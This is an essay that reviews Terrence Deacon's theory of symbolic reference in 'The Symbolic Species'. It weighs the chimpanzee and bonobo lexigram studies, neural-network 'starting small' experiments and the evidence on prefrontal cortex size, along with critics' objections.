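# Terrence Deacon's "The Symbolic Species": symbolic reference, human uniqueness and language models

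## What Deacon means by a symbol

*The Symbolic Species: The Co-evolution of Language and the Brain* (1997), by the American biological anthropologist Terrence Deacon, tries to explain why humans have language and other animals do not. The introduction to Schilhab, Stjernfelt and Deacon's *The Symbolic Species Evolved* (2012), a collection of essays about the book, divides the argument into four hypotheses. The first is that words refer to things in a way that animal signals do not. The second is that the human brain differs from other brains chiefly in its enlarged prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, and in that region's connections. The third is that language and the brain evolved together, because individuals who learned early language more easily had an advantage. The fourth is that the original evolutionary pressure came from sexual fidelity, because men who went hunting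 and the women they left behind needed a way to represent commitments about the future. The other three depend on the first, because if words referred to things just as alarm calls do, the brain would have had nothing special to adapt to.

Deacon approaches symbols by asking why there are no simple languages. *The meaning of meaning in biology and cognitive science* (Sonesson, 2006) takes this puzzle as the heart of the book. Nobody has found another species in the wild with a language of, say, thirty words and two rules for combining them, though nothing obvious prevents it. Many animals learn more complicated behaviour than that and remember large sets of associations, so Deacon concludes that the obstacle is the kind of reference that words have, not complexity or memory.

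### Three ways of referring

For a theory of reference Deacon went to Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American logician and working scientist who founded much of the modern theory of signs. A sign, for Peirce, is something that stands to somebody for something in some respect. The "to somebody" matters. Besides the sign vehicle (the physical thing that does the representing, such as a sound, a mark or a gesture) and its object, there is always an interpretant, the further sign or response that the vehicle produces in whoever interprets it. Peirce then sorted signs by what links vehicle to object. De Villiers, in *Why Peirce matters* (2007), sets the three kinds out roughly like this:

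- An icon represents its object by resembling it. A statue of a mythical beast is an icon, and it would have the same shape whether or not the beast existed.
- An index has a causal connection with its object, or sits next to it in space or time. A thermometer is an index of the temperature around it.
- A symbol represents by convention. Musical notation neither resembles the music nor has any physical connection with it, and it works only for people who know the convention.

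Deacon adopts Peirce's icon and index with some changes but defines the symbol more narrowly, as a sign whose link to its object depends on its place in a system of signs. He also turns Peirce's classification into a hierarchy of abilities, in which an interpreter must be able to understand icons before indices and indices before symbols.

In iconic interpretation, the simplest level for Deacon, an interpreter draws no distinction between two things. A bird scanning a tree trunk, for example, passes over a resting moth because it sees only more bark. Indexical interpretation takes some learning. The smell of smoke resembles earlier smells of smoke, which came with fire, so it brings to mind a fire that is not yet visible. Deacon thinks that every animal with a nervous system interprets things in both ways. He calls the step up to symbols the symbolic threshold, and most of his evidence for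 how hard it is to cross comes from a few chimpanzees who were taught to use keyboard signs.

### A seal in wax

Deacon's clearest worked example, in his chapter of the 2012 volume, is a letter that arrives sealed with wax bearing the impression of a signet ring.

The reader of a sealed letter first has to see that the impression in the wax has the same form as the face of a ring. This likeness makes the impression an icon. It becomes an index when the reader also understands that someone made it by pressing a particular person's ring into hot wax, which indicates that this person sealed the letter. The reader could not infer this without noticing the likeness. To take the impression as a symbol of the sender's position, the reader must also know the social conventions that connect such rings with rank or authority. Neither the shape of the wax nor the way it was made supplies that knowledge,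 and without it the reader has only a likeness and a clue about who sealed the letter.

The symbolic reading fails if any link fails. A reader who suspects that a thief used the ring can't tell who sealed the letter, and so can't infer the sender's rank.

The wax stays the same and only its interpretation changes, so Deacon concludes that being an icon, an index or a symbol is not a property of the object itself. His other examples use marks that people normally call symbols. When a faulty computer fills the screen with random letters, the letters are indices of a malfunction and symbolise nothing. The typed winking face, a semicolon followed by a hyphen and a bracket, uses characters designed for writing, but it refers by looking like a face. Deacon thinks it is a mistake to ask whether such a mark is "really" an icon, a symbol or a mixture of the two, because the answer depends on how the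 mark is interpreted.

### Why arbitrariness is not enough

Many accounts of language define a symbol as an arbitrary sign, such as the word "dog," which doesn't resemble a dog. Critics have pointed out that on this definition the claim that only humans have symbols is false, because most animals can learn an arbitrary association. Deacon agrees that they can, but replies that arbitrariness defines a symbol only negatively. A symbol doesn't have to resemble or correlate with what it refers to, but that doesn't explain how it refers.

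A rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which an experimenter can wire a bar to a reward, learns that pressing the bar brings water when a bell rings. The pairing is as arbitrary as any word's, since a buzzer or a light would have worked as well. But the rat has learned that the bell goes with a certain state of the apparatus. Deacon calls the bell an arbitrary index because the experimenter chose the correlation freely, but the rat depends on there being one.

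He treats the alarm calls of vervet monkeys the same way. These African monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. The troop climbs down from the trees at the eagle call, climbs up into them at the leopard call, and stands upright to peer into the bushes at the snake call. On Deacon's account, the calls' reference evolved from, and still depends on, the repeated conjunction of a predator, a call and a suitable escape. The primatologists who studied the calls compared them to names, and they do resemble names in that they don't sound like the predators and each covers many similar ones. But monkeys who hear a call repeat it as they flee, so the calls are contagious like laughter, unlike the sentence "I just heard a great joke", which people don't repeat just because they hear it.

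A symbol doesn't have to be arbitrary. Many religious symbols openly resemble something and still stand for difficult doctrines. Comparing language to a code doesn't explain how words get their meaning, because a cipher gets its meaning from the language it encodes.

Deacon defines a symbol as doubly conventional. The chevron on a soldier's sleeve has a standard shape, which is one convention, and the rank it marks depends on a second, the whole scheme of ranks. The stick figure on a restroom door also has a standard shape, but it refers through likeness, so it is not a symbol. Deacon also classes a red traffic light as non-symbolic, as an index of a rule. This classification seems less secure than the others, because red, amber and green exclude and replace one another, which already makes them a small system of sorts. The definition doesn't settle how rich the system has to be, and de Villiers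 notes that Deacon himself admits in the 1997 book that it is far from a satisfactory account of how semantic networks are organised.

### Words that point to other words

In *The Symbolic Species*, Deacon bases his case for the system on two contrasts between words and trained associations. Both appear in the passages reprinted in New Learning Online's *Deacon on the Symbolic Species*.

One difference is that a word keeps its meaning when the correlation breaks down. If the bar stops delivering food, the rat's association fades, which psychologists call extinction. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers stop treating the boy's cry as a sign that a wolf is near, so it no longer works as an index. But they still know what "wolf" means, or they could not accuse him of lying. Port's (1999) teaching notes, *Terrence Deacon on Human Signs and Symbols*, extend the point to "unicorn"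 and "dragon". People learn these words from other words, since nobody has ever had the animals to correlate with them.

The other contrast is that words depend on one another. An animal might learn a separate sign for each of ten foods, and it could lose any one of these associations with little effect on the rest. But "wolf" can replace "dog" in many sentences, it combines with "howls" more readily than with "evaporates", and calling an animal a wolf rules out calling it a sheep. Deacon calls these relations of combination, substitution and exclusion token-token relations. In *Why a Brain Capable of Language Evolved Only Once*, he also includes sequential and hierarchical relations among symbols.

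Deacon connects the two ways in which words refer with the distinction between sense and reference introduced by the German logician Gottlob Frege: "Words point to objects (reference) and words point to other words (sense)." This is Deacon's own interpretation. For Frege, sense was the way an expression presents its object, not a relation between expressions. In Deacon's theory, speakers still associate words with things, but a word's link to an object depends mainly on its relations to other words, not on how often the word and object occur together. The link therefore persists even when they stop occurring together.

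### Symbol(index)

If a word's meaning depends on its position among other words, something still has to connect a particular utterance to a particular thing. Deacon took up this problem after the book, and in his 2012 chapter he states his conclusion as a hypothesis about logic.

In predicate logic the basic unit is F(x), a predicate F applied to an argument x. "Is green" takes one argument, "is next to" takes two and "gives" takes three. Without arguments, a predicate makes no claim about anything. Deacon proposes that this form reflects how symbolic reference depends on indexical reference. He writes the pattern as Symbol(index), where the predicate is the symbol and the argument is the index, which points to what the predicate is about.

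Deacon's example is the word "smooth". Said on its own, it only calls up an abstract property. When the speaker is running a hand along a table top or pointing at a lake without waves, it refers to the table or the lake. No gesture is needed if speaker and listener are already attending to the same thing, such as a flawlessly performed action. With or without a gesture, something present or causally connected fixes what the word refers to. This is the word's indexical grounding, and Deacon holds that without it the word has sense but no reference.

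Sentences usually contain words that point to things, such as "this" and "that". Deacon also counts quantifiers such as "some" and "all", which he regards as symbolising the results of pointing at one thing after another. The grounding can also be indirect, because one indication can lead to another. Uneven wear on a tyre indicates that the wheels are out of line, which may in turn indicate a careless owner. In the same way, a pronoun can point to an earlier phrase, and through it to whatever that phrase picks out. Text can therefore ground later text, provided the earlier text is itself grounded.

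The hypothesis is compatible with the fable because the two claims are about different things. The fable shows that "wolf", as an item of vocabulary, needs no steady correlation with wolves. The hypothesis says that a particular use of the word needs a tie to some place, time or thing. The boy's cry is tied to the hillside where he is with his sheep at that moment, so the villagers know where to look and can find the cry false, not just empty. The 1997 book says that the word's "symbolic reference" remains when the correlation fails. In the later vocabulary, it would be more exact to say that the word's sense remains and that each use has to establish its reference again.

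Cases like "smooth" show that an index can be enough to turn a bare word into a remark about something, but they don't show that every meaningful statement has an index. General statements such as "water is wet" are awkward for that claim, because there is no particular water to point at. Deacon answers that "water", used generally, already refers unambiguously, so pointing would be redundant. He may be right, but then it is unclear what the index in the sentence is. He also derives a good deal of grammar from the hypothesis, which is a separate test of it.

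### The quarrel over Peirce

Students of Peirce have complained about the book since it appeared. The least important part of their complaint is that it is unfaithful to Peirce. Bennett (2015), in *The semiotic life cycle and The Symbolic Species*, accepts that Deacon never set out to build a strictly Peircean model, but objects that the model is too simple. Besides dividing signs into icons, indices and symbols, Peirce's 1903 classification sorts them by the kind of vehicle they have (such as a one-off mark or a repeatable type, which he called a legisign) and by how they bear on their interpretant (as a term, a proposition or an argument). Together these divisions give ten classes of sign, but the 1997 book uses only the icon, index and symbol.

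In a chapter of the volume edited by Schilhab and colleagues, Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen argues that Peirce saw communication as continuous across all sign users and would probably not have accepted a border between humans and the rest. Pietarinen also finds it surprising that Deacon wrote a book about symbols without discussing where conventions come from. The point about continuity is a reason not to cite Peirce as an authority for human uniqueness, but it doesn't weaken the uniqueness claim itself, which Deacon has to support with evidence anyway.

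Sonesson criticizes Deacon's definitions, while disclaiming any wish to defend Peircean orthodoxy. In Sonesson's view, the bird that takes a moth for bark has not interpreted a sign at all. A picture works as a picture only for a viewer who sees that it differs from the thing depicted. Sonesson takes this idea from the psychologist Jean Piaget. A child who lets a pebble stand for a sweet knows that the pebble is not one. For the vervets, the question becomes whether the monkeys take the call as distinct from the dangerous situation or merely as part of it. Sonesson concludes that Deacon's "symbol" conflates three properties: being conventional, being distinct from the object in the user's mind, and belonging to a system. The resulting categories are also strange, since the book counts etiquette and rule-governed games as language-like but groups a portrait with laughs and alarm calls.

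This is the most damaging criticism, because an animal could conceivably have one of those features without the others. Deacon's best reply is to define a symbol by its membership of a system alone, which is more or less what his later writing does.

The linguist Stephen Cowley made a different criticism in 2002. He read Deacon as a "token-realist", someone who thinks that brains contain inner word-like items with fixed values and process language by mapping speech onto them, and called this the theory's Achilles heel. De Villiers replies that Cowley takes "symbol" in the sense used by computational theories of mind. Deacon does speak of neurological tokens, but he compares them to buoys that mark out a course. The symbol is the set of relations among such tokens, so it has no location in the brain, and people have to learn those relations because evolution cannot build them in. The book's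 wording favors de Villiers's reading, though Deacon's use of "token" made Cowley's misreading easy.

Deacon himself has conceded a different fault. His 2012 chapter sets out to clear up confusions caused by the book's "compositional" account, on which indices seem to consist of icons and symbols of indices. Port's notes read it this way, saying that a symbol is constructed from two or more indices, and even de Villiers, defending Deacon, describes symbolic relationships as composed of indexical ones. In the chapter Deacon writes, "Indices are not made of icons and symbols are not made of indices." Icons, indices and symbols are successive stages in interpreting the same vehicle, as with the wax, and a later paper by Deacon on signs in the nervous system calls them phases of an interpretive process. This matters for anyone trying to teach symbols to a creature that lacks them. If symbols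 were composed of indices, a learner might acquire them by accumulating enough associations, but on the corrected account it has to interpret signs it already knows in a new way.

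## Why symbols are hard to learn: the ape experiments

Animals learn largely by noticing which things occur together. This works for most of what an animal needs to know, because past correlations usually continue to hold. Deacon argues that it works badly for words, because what a word refers to depends so much on its relations to other words. A learner still has to begin with correlations between signs and things, since nothing else connects an unfamiliar sign to the world. It then has to give those correlations less weight and attend to which signs go together.

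Deacon describes learning symbols as both learning and unlearning, and for most animals the effort would not be worthwhile. The associations a learner picks up are of little use until the whole set of signs is in place. In a passage from the book copied into the podcaster Dwarkesh's reading notes, Deacon calls the obvious sign-object pairings "learning potholes". A learner who settles for them has no reason to look further. *Excerpts from Terrence Deacon `The Symbolic Species'* (Port, 1999) reproduces the book's account of how a learner gets past these pairings and crosses the symbolic threshold, through what Deacon calls a change of mnemonic strategy. Instead of remembering each association separately, the learner finds a regularity that the associations share, and can then let go of the details.

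### Two verbs and four nouns

Deacon's main example is a study that the psychologists Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and Duane Rumbaugh ran with chimpanzees in the 1970s, at the Yerkes primate center in Atlanta. The chimpanzees used a keyboard marked with lexigrams, geometric figures that served as words. Chimpanzees in earlier projects had learned many signs for objects and activities, but it was unclear whether they could combine them, so the researchers reduced the task to six keys. Two keys worked as verbs. One, usually translated as "give", made a dispenser deliver solid food, and the other, "pour", made it deliver a drink. The other four keys named two foods and two drinks. To get a banana, a chimpanzee pressed "give" and then "banana".

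The chimpanzees learned the four correct pairs one at a time. They failed when the researchers then offered all the keys together, so that an animal had to choose the pair that suited what it wanted and what the machine contained. Some kept repeating the pair they had learned most recently, and others strung all the options together. The training had taught them to pair "give" with "banana", but not to avoid pairing "pour" with "banana".

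Deacon counts the possibilities to show how much the training had left open. He says that six keys allow 720 ordered sequences "or 64 possible ordered pairs". The 720 is right for sequences that use every key once (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), but the 64 is a mistake. With six choices for the first key and five for the second there are 30 ordered pairs, or 36 if the animal may press the same key twice. Sixty-four is two to the sixth power, the number of ways to pick any selection of six keys while ignoring order, which may be where the figure came from. The 30 pairs break down like this, with "banana" and "juice" as sample items:

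| Kind of pair | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Verb, then an item that suits it | give banana | 4 |
| Verb, then an item that doesn't | pour banana | 4 |
| Item, then verb | banana give | 8 |
| Two items | banana juice | 12 |
| Two verbs | give pour | 2 |

The training had rewarded four pairs of keys and left the animals to work out that the other 26 were wrong. The animals also didn't know that a request had to be two keys long. Six keys allow 1,956 sequences of one to six keys without repeats.

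These numbers matter less than Deacon suggests. Thirty pairs is not many for an animal that can sit through thousands of trials, and Deacon himself insists that complexity is not what keeps other species from language. His better point is that a chimpanzee is unlikely to start by guessing that one class of keys goes with another. It is more likely to try the number of presses or a key's position, colour or shape, and four examples do little to steer it away from these guesses.

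The researchers therefore set out to teach the animals what was irrelevant. Because a trainer can't withhold a reward for a mistake until the animal makes it, they first trained the chimpanzees to make a specific error, such as choosing keys by position, and then stopped rewarding it. This took thousands of trials, but by the end the chimpanzees produced correct pairs almost every time. When the researchers introduced a new food with a new lexigram, some of the animals used it correctly at once or after a few errors, whereas earlier items had taken hundreds. Deacon estimates that learning became more than a hundred times as efficient.

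In Deacon's explanation, the chimpanzees had already learned a system that had a place for the new key. If the key named a food, it would follow "give" and could replace "banana", so they didn't have to learn the correlation between key and food from scratch.

A simpler explanation would also fit the results. An animal that had learned to press "give" for solids and "pour" for liquids could choose the right verb from the look of the new item, and the right second key because it was the only unfamiliar one. A defender of Deacon could reply that choosing by elimination already uses the relations among signs. Even so, quick learning of new items doesn't show on its own that the animals had grasped a system.

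### Sherman, Austin and Lana

In 1980, Savage-Rumbaugh's group published a more informative test. It compared Sherman and Austin, two chimpanzees from the systematic training, with Lana, who had learned many more lexigrams on the same keyboard by simple pairing.

All three first learned to sort objects, putting foods in one pan and tools in another. Lana needed far fewer trials than the other two. All three also correctly sorted foods and tools that were new to the task, so they could tell the two classes apart. Next they learned, slowly, to label the original objects by pressing one lexigram for any food and another for any tool. When the experimenters then introduced two new foods and two new tools, Sherman and Austin labelled them almost without error. Lana failed, became unsettled, and in later trials ignored what she had already learned, as though each item were a new problem.

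The difference can't come from how the objects looked, because Lana had successfully used the same likenesses when sorting into pans. Deacon concludes that Lana had learned to press the "food" key in response to certain objects, while Sherman and Austin treated it as a category that could include new ones. Sherman and Austin also learned to apply the labels to other lexigrams, with no object present. This is the most impressive result of the series, because the figure on the banana key doesn't look like food, so a chimpanzee has to go by what the figure stands for to class it as food.

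It is less clear that the system of combinations produced this ability. In an admiring review of the book, the linguist Hudson (2001) complains that Deacon never separates two kinds of relation among words. Some words can follow one another in a sentence, such as "give" and "banana", and some can replace one another, such as "banana" and "bread". The long training mainly taught which keys could follow which, but the test with foods and tools required grouping keys of the same kind. Practice at the first task might well help with the second, but Deacon needs to explain how.

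On a more sceptical reading of the whole research programme, the apes' exchanges could look like conversation even if each animal had learned only a chain of responses. Sherman and Austin had used their keyboards to tell each other which food a container held. In 1980 the psychologists Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner staged a similar exchange between two pigeons, Jack and Jill. Jack pecked a key marked "What color?". Jill looked behind a curtain at a coloured light and pecked the letter for that colour. Jack pecked "Thank you", which gave Jill food, and then earned food by pecking the matching colour. The experimenters had trained each step with rewards.

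Savage-Rumbaugh answered doubts of this kind by asking for more than correct key presses. In *Spontaneous Symbol Acquisition and Communicative Use By Pygmy Chimpanzees (Pan paniscus)*, Savage-Rumbaugh, McDonald and colleagues (1986) distinguish associational use of a sign, which is tied to a routine, from representational use, which isn't. They thought the first ape-language researchers, including Duane Rumbaugh, had been too quick to assume representational use. The chimpanzees Sherman, Austin and Lana could at first request things that they couldn't name, and name things that they couldn't request. A child who asks for a teddy bear and is shown a toy duck can say "duck" without confusing the two words, but the chimpanzees needed special training to do this. Sherman and Austin also needed a year and a half of practice before they could fetch a requested item from another room, which children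 do at about 18 months.

After that training, they used lexigrams in ways that had no parallel in the pigeon experiment. They began showing people objects together with the right lexigram, without being prompted. Austin had learned the lexigram "scare" in a game with a mask, and he used it when someone carried a screaming chimpanzee past the window.

This defends the apes against the comparison with pigeons, but it complicates Deacon's use of them. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues say Sherman and Austin began using lexigrams representationally once they had learned to separate naming from requesting and to fetch absent objects. Deacon credits their training on which lexigrams could be combined. Both animals had both kinds of training, and Lana is the only comparison, so the results can't show which kind mattered. Perhaps they first learned what a name is for, and learned the system of relations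 afterwards. Deacon says he chose the study because it portrays symbol learning so clearly, not because he thinks it is representative, and it works better as an illustration of his theory than as a test of it.

### Kanzi

The next apes to learn lexigrams seemed not to need the long training. In the early 1980s, Savage-Rumbaugh's team tried to teach the keyboard to Matata, a wild-born bonobo. Bonobos, or pygmy chimpanzees, are a different species from the common chimpanzees in the earlier studies. Linguistic Discovery's *Did Kanzi the bonobo understand language?* recounts that Matata never really caught on, but her adopted son Kanzi had been paying attention without anyone noticing.

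Kanzi was six months old when he first sat in on the lessons, according to the philosopher of science Lloyd (2004) in *Kanzi, evolution, and language*. At around two he began to use the keyboard on his own initiative. On the first day of his formal training, he already used several lexigrams correctly, and he eventually used about 90. His half-sister Mulika began at eleven months. Neither needed to be taught the difference between naming and requesting. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues describe what the two animals did while people around them used lexigrams in daily life. They stress that this was unplanned and was not an experiment.

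They suspected that Kanzi succeeded because he was a bonobo. Bonobos make more eye contact than common chimpanzees and have more elaborate gestures and calls, and earlier researchers had thought them brighter. Deacon proposes instead that Kanzi succeeded because he was so immature. In a sentence Lloyd quotes from the book, Deacon says the case forces attention away from "something intrinsic to the species" and towards maturation.

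The best evidence on this comes from a later project described by Lloyd. Karen Brakke and Savage-Rumbaugh raised a bonobo and a common chimpanzee together for four years in surroundings like Kanzi's. Some differences between the two remained, but the chimpanzee also acquired the basic skills, which earlier chimpanzees had acquired only in part or after heavy drilling. This is evidence against species being the whole explanation. It doesn't establish that age was the cause, because the co-reared chimpanzee not only started earlier than Sherman and Austin but also learned lexigrams from everyday use instead of drills. Comparing Matata with Kanzi doesn't isolate age either, because Matata was older and had also grown up in the wild. To settle the matter, researchers would need to give an adult ape Kanzi's surroundings from the start.

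If Kanzi did cross the symbolic threshold, he did so without the thousands of trials that the earlier study used to rule out wrong combinations. In that case, ordinary use must contain enough information about which signs go together, at least for a learner who is ready to pick it up.

### Learning with a poor memory

Deacon thinks that young learners have an advantage because they remember less. An animal with an excellent memory can store each successful sequence of signs whole, along with the occasion on which it worked, and doesn't need to learn a rule as long as the stored sequences bring rewards. A learner that forgets most of the details keeps only what recurs over many occasions, and the relations among signs recur most. The book applies the same idea to grammar. According to Hudson, Deacon holds that a small child's short attention and memory filter out links between distant words,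 which would only confuse a child still working out the simple patterns.

Deacon concludes that a learner that detects correlations faster will also commit to them sooner, so this kind of intelligence raises the threshold for learning symbols. Lana fits the pattern, since she was the quickest at sorting objects into pans and the only one to fail with the labels. But she is only one animal, and her training had also been different.

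Deacon also says that learning a first symbol is hard because it "requires holding a lot of potential combinations in mind at once", which seems to need a good memory and so to conflict with his other claim. The two claims are compatible if the learner's memory is short at first and grows later, so that the learner picks up simple relations early and can handle the complicated ones when it meets them.

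A computer model works in this way. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small network to read sentences one word at a time and predict the next word. The sentences came from an artificial language with a few nouns and verbs. Verbs agreed with their subjects, and a relative clause could separate the two, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network received each word as an arbitrary code that carried no information about the word's meaning or part of speech. It fed its internal state back to itself at each step, which gave it a memory of earlier words.

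Trained on the full language from the outset, the network failed. It might match a verb with a distant subject and then get an easier agreement wrong, predicting "the girl chase" inside a relative clause. Elman then tried two remedies:

- He began with 10,000 simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones over five phases, until every sentence was complex. The network learned the language and handled new sentences well.
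- He kept the full language throughout but wiped the network's memory after every three or four words. In later phases he let it run for four or five words, then five or six, then six or seven, and finally without interruption. The first phase took longer than before, twelve passes through the data instead of five, but the network ended up performing just as well.

Elman thought the second remedy was more realistic, because children's memories grow as they age and adults don't hide relative clauses from them. He called the effect "starting small" and suggested that limited memory in childhood may be necessary for learning something as complex as language.

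The result did not hold up well. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, built similar networks and gave them languages closer to English, in which, for instance, anyone can walk but only a human can walk something else, which has to be a dog. They compared training on the full mixture with training that began with simple sentences, over six versions of the language and twenty runs of each combination. Beginning with simple sentences did not improve results for any of the six versions, and overall it made them worse. The disadvantage grew as the content of relative clauses became more closely tied to the nouns they described, as it is in real sentences. Beginning with simple sentences was a particular hindrance in the version most like Elman's own, which had number agreement but no restrictions of meaning.

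It is harder to say why Elman's network failed on the full language. His settings differed a good deal from Rohde and Plaut's. For example, he reported initial connection strengths within 0.001 of zero, while theirs ranged between -1 and 1. But Elman said that the failure recurred when he varied such settings. Rohde and Plaut could get a reliable benefit from starting small only under what they call very contrived circumstances.

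Tests on more recent language models, neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text, have mostly had similar results. The BabyLM Challenge of 2023 was a competition to train such models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Many entrants ordered their training material from easy to hard, but the organisers reported that this was largely unsuccessful, with modest gains in some cases.

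Kanzi may still have benefited from a poor memory, because Rohde and Plaut's simulations did not test the difficulty that Deacon describes. That difficulty arises in pairing signs with objects, and in the simulations words occurred only with other words. The simulations do count against his broader claim that a learner who is quick to detect correlations will miss the pattern behind them. The networks learned only from the statistics of word order, and they picked up the simple regularities first and the complex ones later, without anyone restricting their memory or simplifying their sentences.

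## Is symbolic reference uniquely human?

Deacon would count even a system with five or ten words and a toddler's two-word combinations as a language, in any medium, provided that its signs refer symbolically and combine by rules. He thinks mathematics and musical scores might qualify, but birdsong, whale song and honeybee dances do not.

Deacon thinks the absence of even such simple languages in other species counts against both usual explanations of language, a bigger brain and an inborn grammar. A bigger brain would help with a huge vocabulary, and an inborn grammar would help with many interlocking rules, but a language with ten words and two rules needs neither. He also argues against the idea that other species simply have no use for language, because pets and livestock have lived among talking people for thousands of years, yet there is no well-documented case of a pet that understands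 speech beyond rote learning.

His own explanation has four steps:

1. Symbolic reference is what holds other species back. Researchers can't properly test an animal's grasp of grammar until it has some symbols to arrange.
2. Some human ancestors nevertheless began to communicate with a few symbols, although their brains were no better suited to the task than those of the ablest animals today.
3. Symbols then became part of the environment in which these people lived, much as a dam creates the pond to which beavers have adapted. In this symbolic niche, natural selection favoured brains that made symbols easier to learn.
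4. The prefrontal cortex changed most, because it does the kind of processing that learning symbols requires.

Deacon takes the robustness of language as evidence of a long history of selection. Only the most severely brain-damaged children fail to develop any language, which would be surprising if it were a late addition to an ape's brain.

### Overriding what worked before

The evidence linking symbols to the prefrontal cortex comes largely from experiments with brain-damaged monkeys. In one, a monkey watches an experimenter hide food in one of two containers, waits a few seconds behind a blind, and then retrieves the food. When the experimenter uses the other container on the next trial, a monkey with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex tends to look where it found food before, which shows that it remembers the earlier trial. In another task, one cue means the food is under the lit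 lamp and a different cue means it is under the unlit one. Monkeys with damage to a neighbouring area have trouble learning this.

Deacon thinks these tasks share an implicit "not". The animal has to use what it has just learned as a reason to do something else. This takes more than holding back a response, because monkeys with prefrontal damage can generally do simple tasks that only require waiting. In his theory, learning symbols requires something similar, since the learner must override the links between signs and objects that it learned first.

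The parallel is plausible, but Deacon goes further and says it is hard to imagine any other practical domain that would favour such a shift in learning. His own evidence suggests that foraging is one. Monkeys with prefrontal damage also do badly when food is hidden in many wells, because they keep returning to wells they have already emptied, and Deacon notes that foraging animals face this problem. He could answer that foragers need only a little of the ability and that more of it would slow ordinary learning, but that would need evidence of the slowdown, which the lesion experiments don't provide.

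### Recursion without an innate grammar

Recursion means placing one structure inside another of the same kind, as in "the boat that the man who called yesterday wants to sell". The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that humans have an innate capacity for it. Deacon thinks the ability to use symbols already provides it. The physical form or position of an icon or index limits what it can represent, but a symbol has no such limit, so it can stand for other symbols, including combinations of them. For example, the pronoun "it" can replace a word, a phrase or an entire story.

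Deacon also tries to derive rules of grammar from the need to ground symbols in indices. English speakers accept "John found candy and gum in his shoe" but reject "What did John find candy and in his shoe?" For Deacon, the question fails because it separates a symbol from the index that should fix its reference. If he is right, children wouldn't need to inherit such rules, because they already understand pointing and notice when a listener can't tell what they are talking about. Linguists can check his prediction that languages that mark these indexing functions on the words themselves should allow freer word order.

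Chomsky (2000), in *Linguistics and Brain Science*, identifies the cognitive system of language with a recursive procedure that generates expressions, which separate systems for thought and speech then use. Some of the units this procedure works with show up barely or not at all in the sounds of a sentence. From this standpoint, Deacon has explained why a phrase may stand where a word could, but not what builds the phrase or why people build some structures and never others. The rejected question about candy is a good example for the Chomskyan side. Its reference is reasonably clear, since a listener can work out that the answer is "gum", but the question still sounds wrong.

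Deacon's claim about recursion is also hard to test against human languages, because a language without recursion would not refute it. He says that symbols make recursion possible, not that every speaker must use it. The claim would be refuted if an animal used recursion without symbols.

Deacon has the better case on the evolution of innate grammar. A letter in the review Inference points to computational models in which languages change too quickly for biological evolution to fix specific constraints on their form. But the letter also raises the question of how brains could adapt to language if languages adapt to brains first. This is also a problem for Deacon's claim that brains and language co-evolved. His best answer is that vocabulary and grammar change while the basic difficulty of learning symbols stays the same in every language, so selection has a fixed target.

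### How large is the human prefrontal cortex?

Deacon estimates that the human prefrontal cortex is at least twice the size it would be in an ape with a human-sized brain. He has to imagine such an ape because the parts of a brain don't all grow in proportion. He extrapolates from two sets of primate measurements, and one of his main comparisons uses cortical surface areas from a 1968 handbook by Blinkov and Glezer.

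Deacon attributes the enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex to competition between nerve fibres for space in the developing brain. A region with more incoming fibres gets more space. An ape with a human-sized brain would have an immense body and much larger eyes. Because the human body is small for its brain, the senses and muscles take up less of the cortex than expected. The prefrontal region, whose input comes mostly from elsewhere in the brain, gains the space they leave. It then sends out more fibres, which gives it more influence over what other regions do.

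Deacon also uses this mechanism to date the process, because fossils preserve the ratio of brain to body. The ratio began to rise about two million years ago, with *Homo habilis*, and continued to rise for roughly a million and a half years. He infers that the prefrontal cortex was growing throughout, and that some simple symbolic communication began before this growth. In a passage of the book reproduced by New Learning Online, he calls symbolic reference the "prime mover" of the change.

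In *Language's Source* (1998), an otherwise enthusiastic review of the book in American Scientist, the anthropologist Ralph Holloway disputes the measurements. The surface areas come from work the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann published in 1912, which nobody had properly replicated. Holloway fitted a curve to Brodmann's data for other primates on logarithmic scales, the usual method for comparing animals of very different sizes. He found the human prefrontal cortex to be 50 percent larger than expected, a sizeable excess but well short of double.

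Two other studies cited in the review found no excess. In 1990, Uylings and colleagues found that the human prefrontal cortex is almost exactly the size expected for a primate with that much cortex, although they used an orangutan for comparison, not a chimpanzee. In 1997, Semendeferi and colleagues used brain scans and found that the frontal lobe takes up about the same share of the brain in chimpanzees and humans. This evidence is weaker because they measured the whole lobe, which includes areas that control movement. Holloway complains that Deacon dealt with these results in a footnote.

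Later measurements still conflict. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* (van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies, including Donahue and colleagues (2018), as showing that the human prefrontal cortex has grown selectively in tissue volume. But it also cites Gabi and colleagues (2016), who found no relative increase in the number of prefrontal neurons.

The neuron count matters more for Deacon's argument, because his mechanism depends on how many fibres the prefrontal cortex sends out. If the human prefrontal cortex has only the neurons expected for a cortex of its size, it has no obvious source of extra fibres. Human prefrontal neurons do have larger branches and denser connections, which might increase the region's influence, but that would be a different explanation from Deacon's. The "at least twice" estimate now looks too high, and whether the region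 is disproportionately large at all remains unsettled. These doubts don't affect the argument that symbols are hard to learn, but they weaken the inference from brain anatomy to two million years of symbol use.

### What apes and dolphins can learn

Deacon expects that a number of species could develop some symbolic ability if people gave them enough support. He claims that only humans evolved symbolic communication of their own, and that only humans readily learn it as a matter of course. The bonobo Kanzi is some evidence against the second claim because he learned lexigrams without drills, though people still had to supply the keyboard and use it around him every day.

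Lyn and Christopher (2020) argue in *How Environment Can Reveal Semantic Capacities in Nonhuman Animals* that the evidence shows the capacity for meaningful symbols isn't unique to humans. They define a symbol as an arbitrary, culturally defined sign that evokes a mental representation of its object, and they think trained animals can use symbols in this sense. One of their examples is a dolphin that had learned to press a "yes" or a "no" paddle to answer whether an object was in its pool. When its trainers told it to take one object to another that was missing, it carried the first object to the "no" paddle, although nobody had taught it to.

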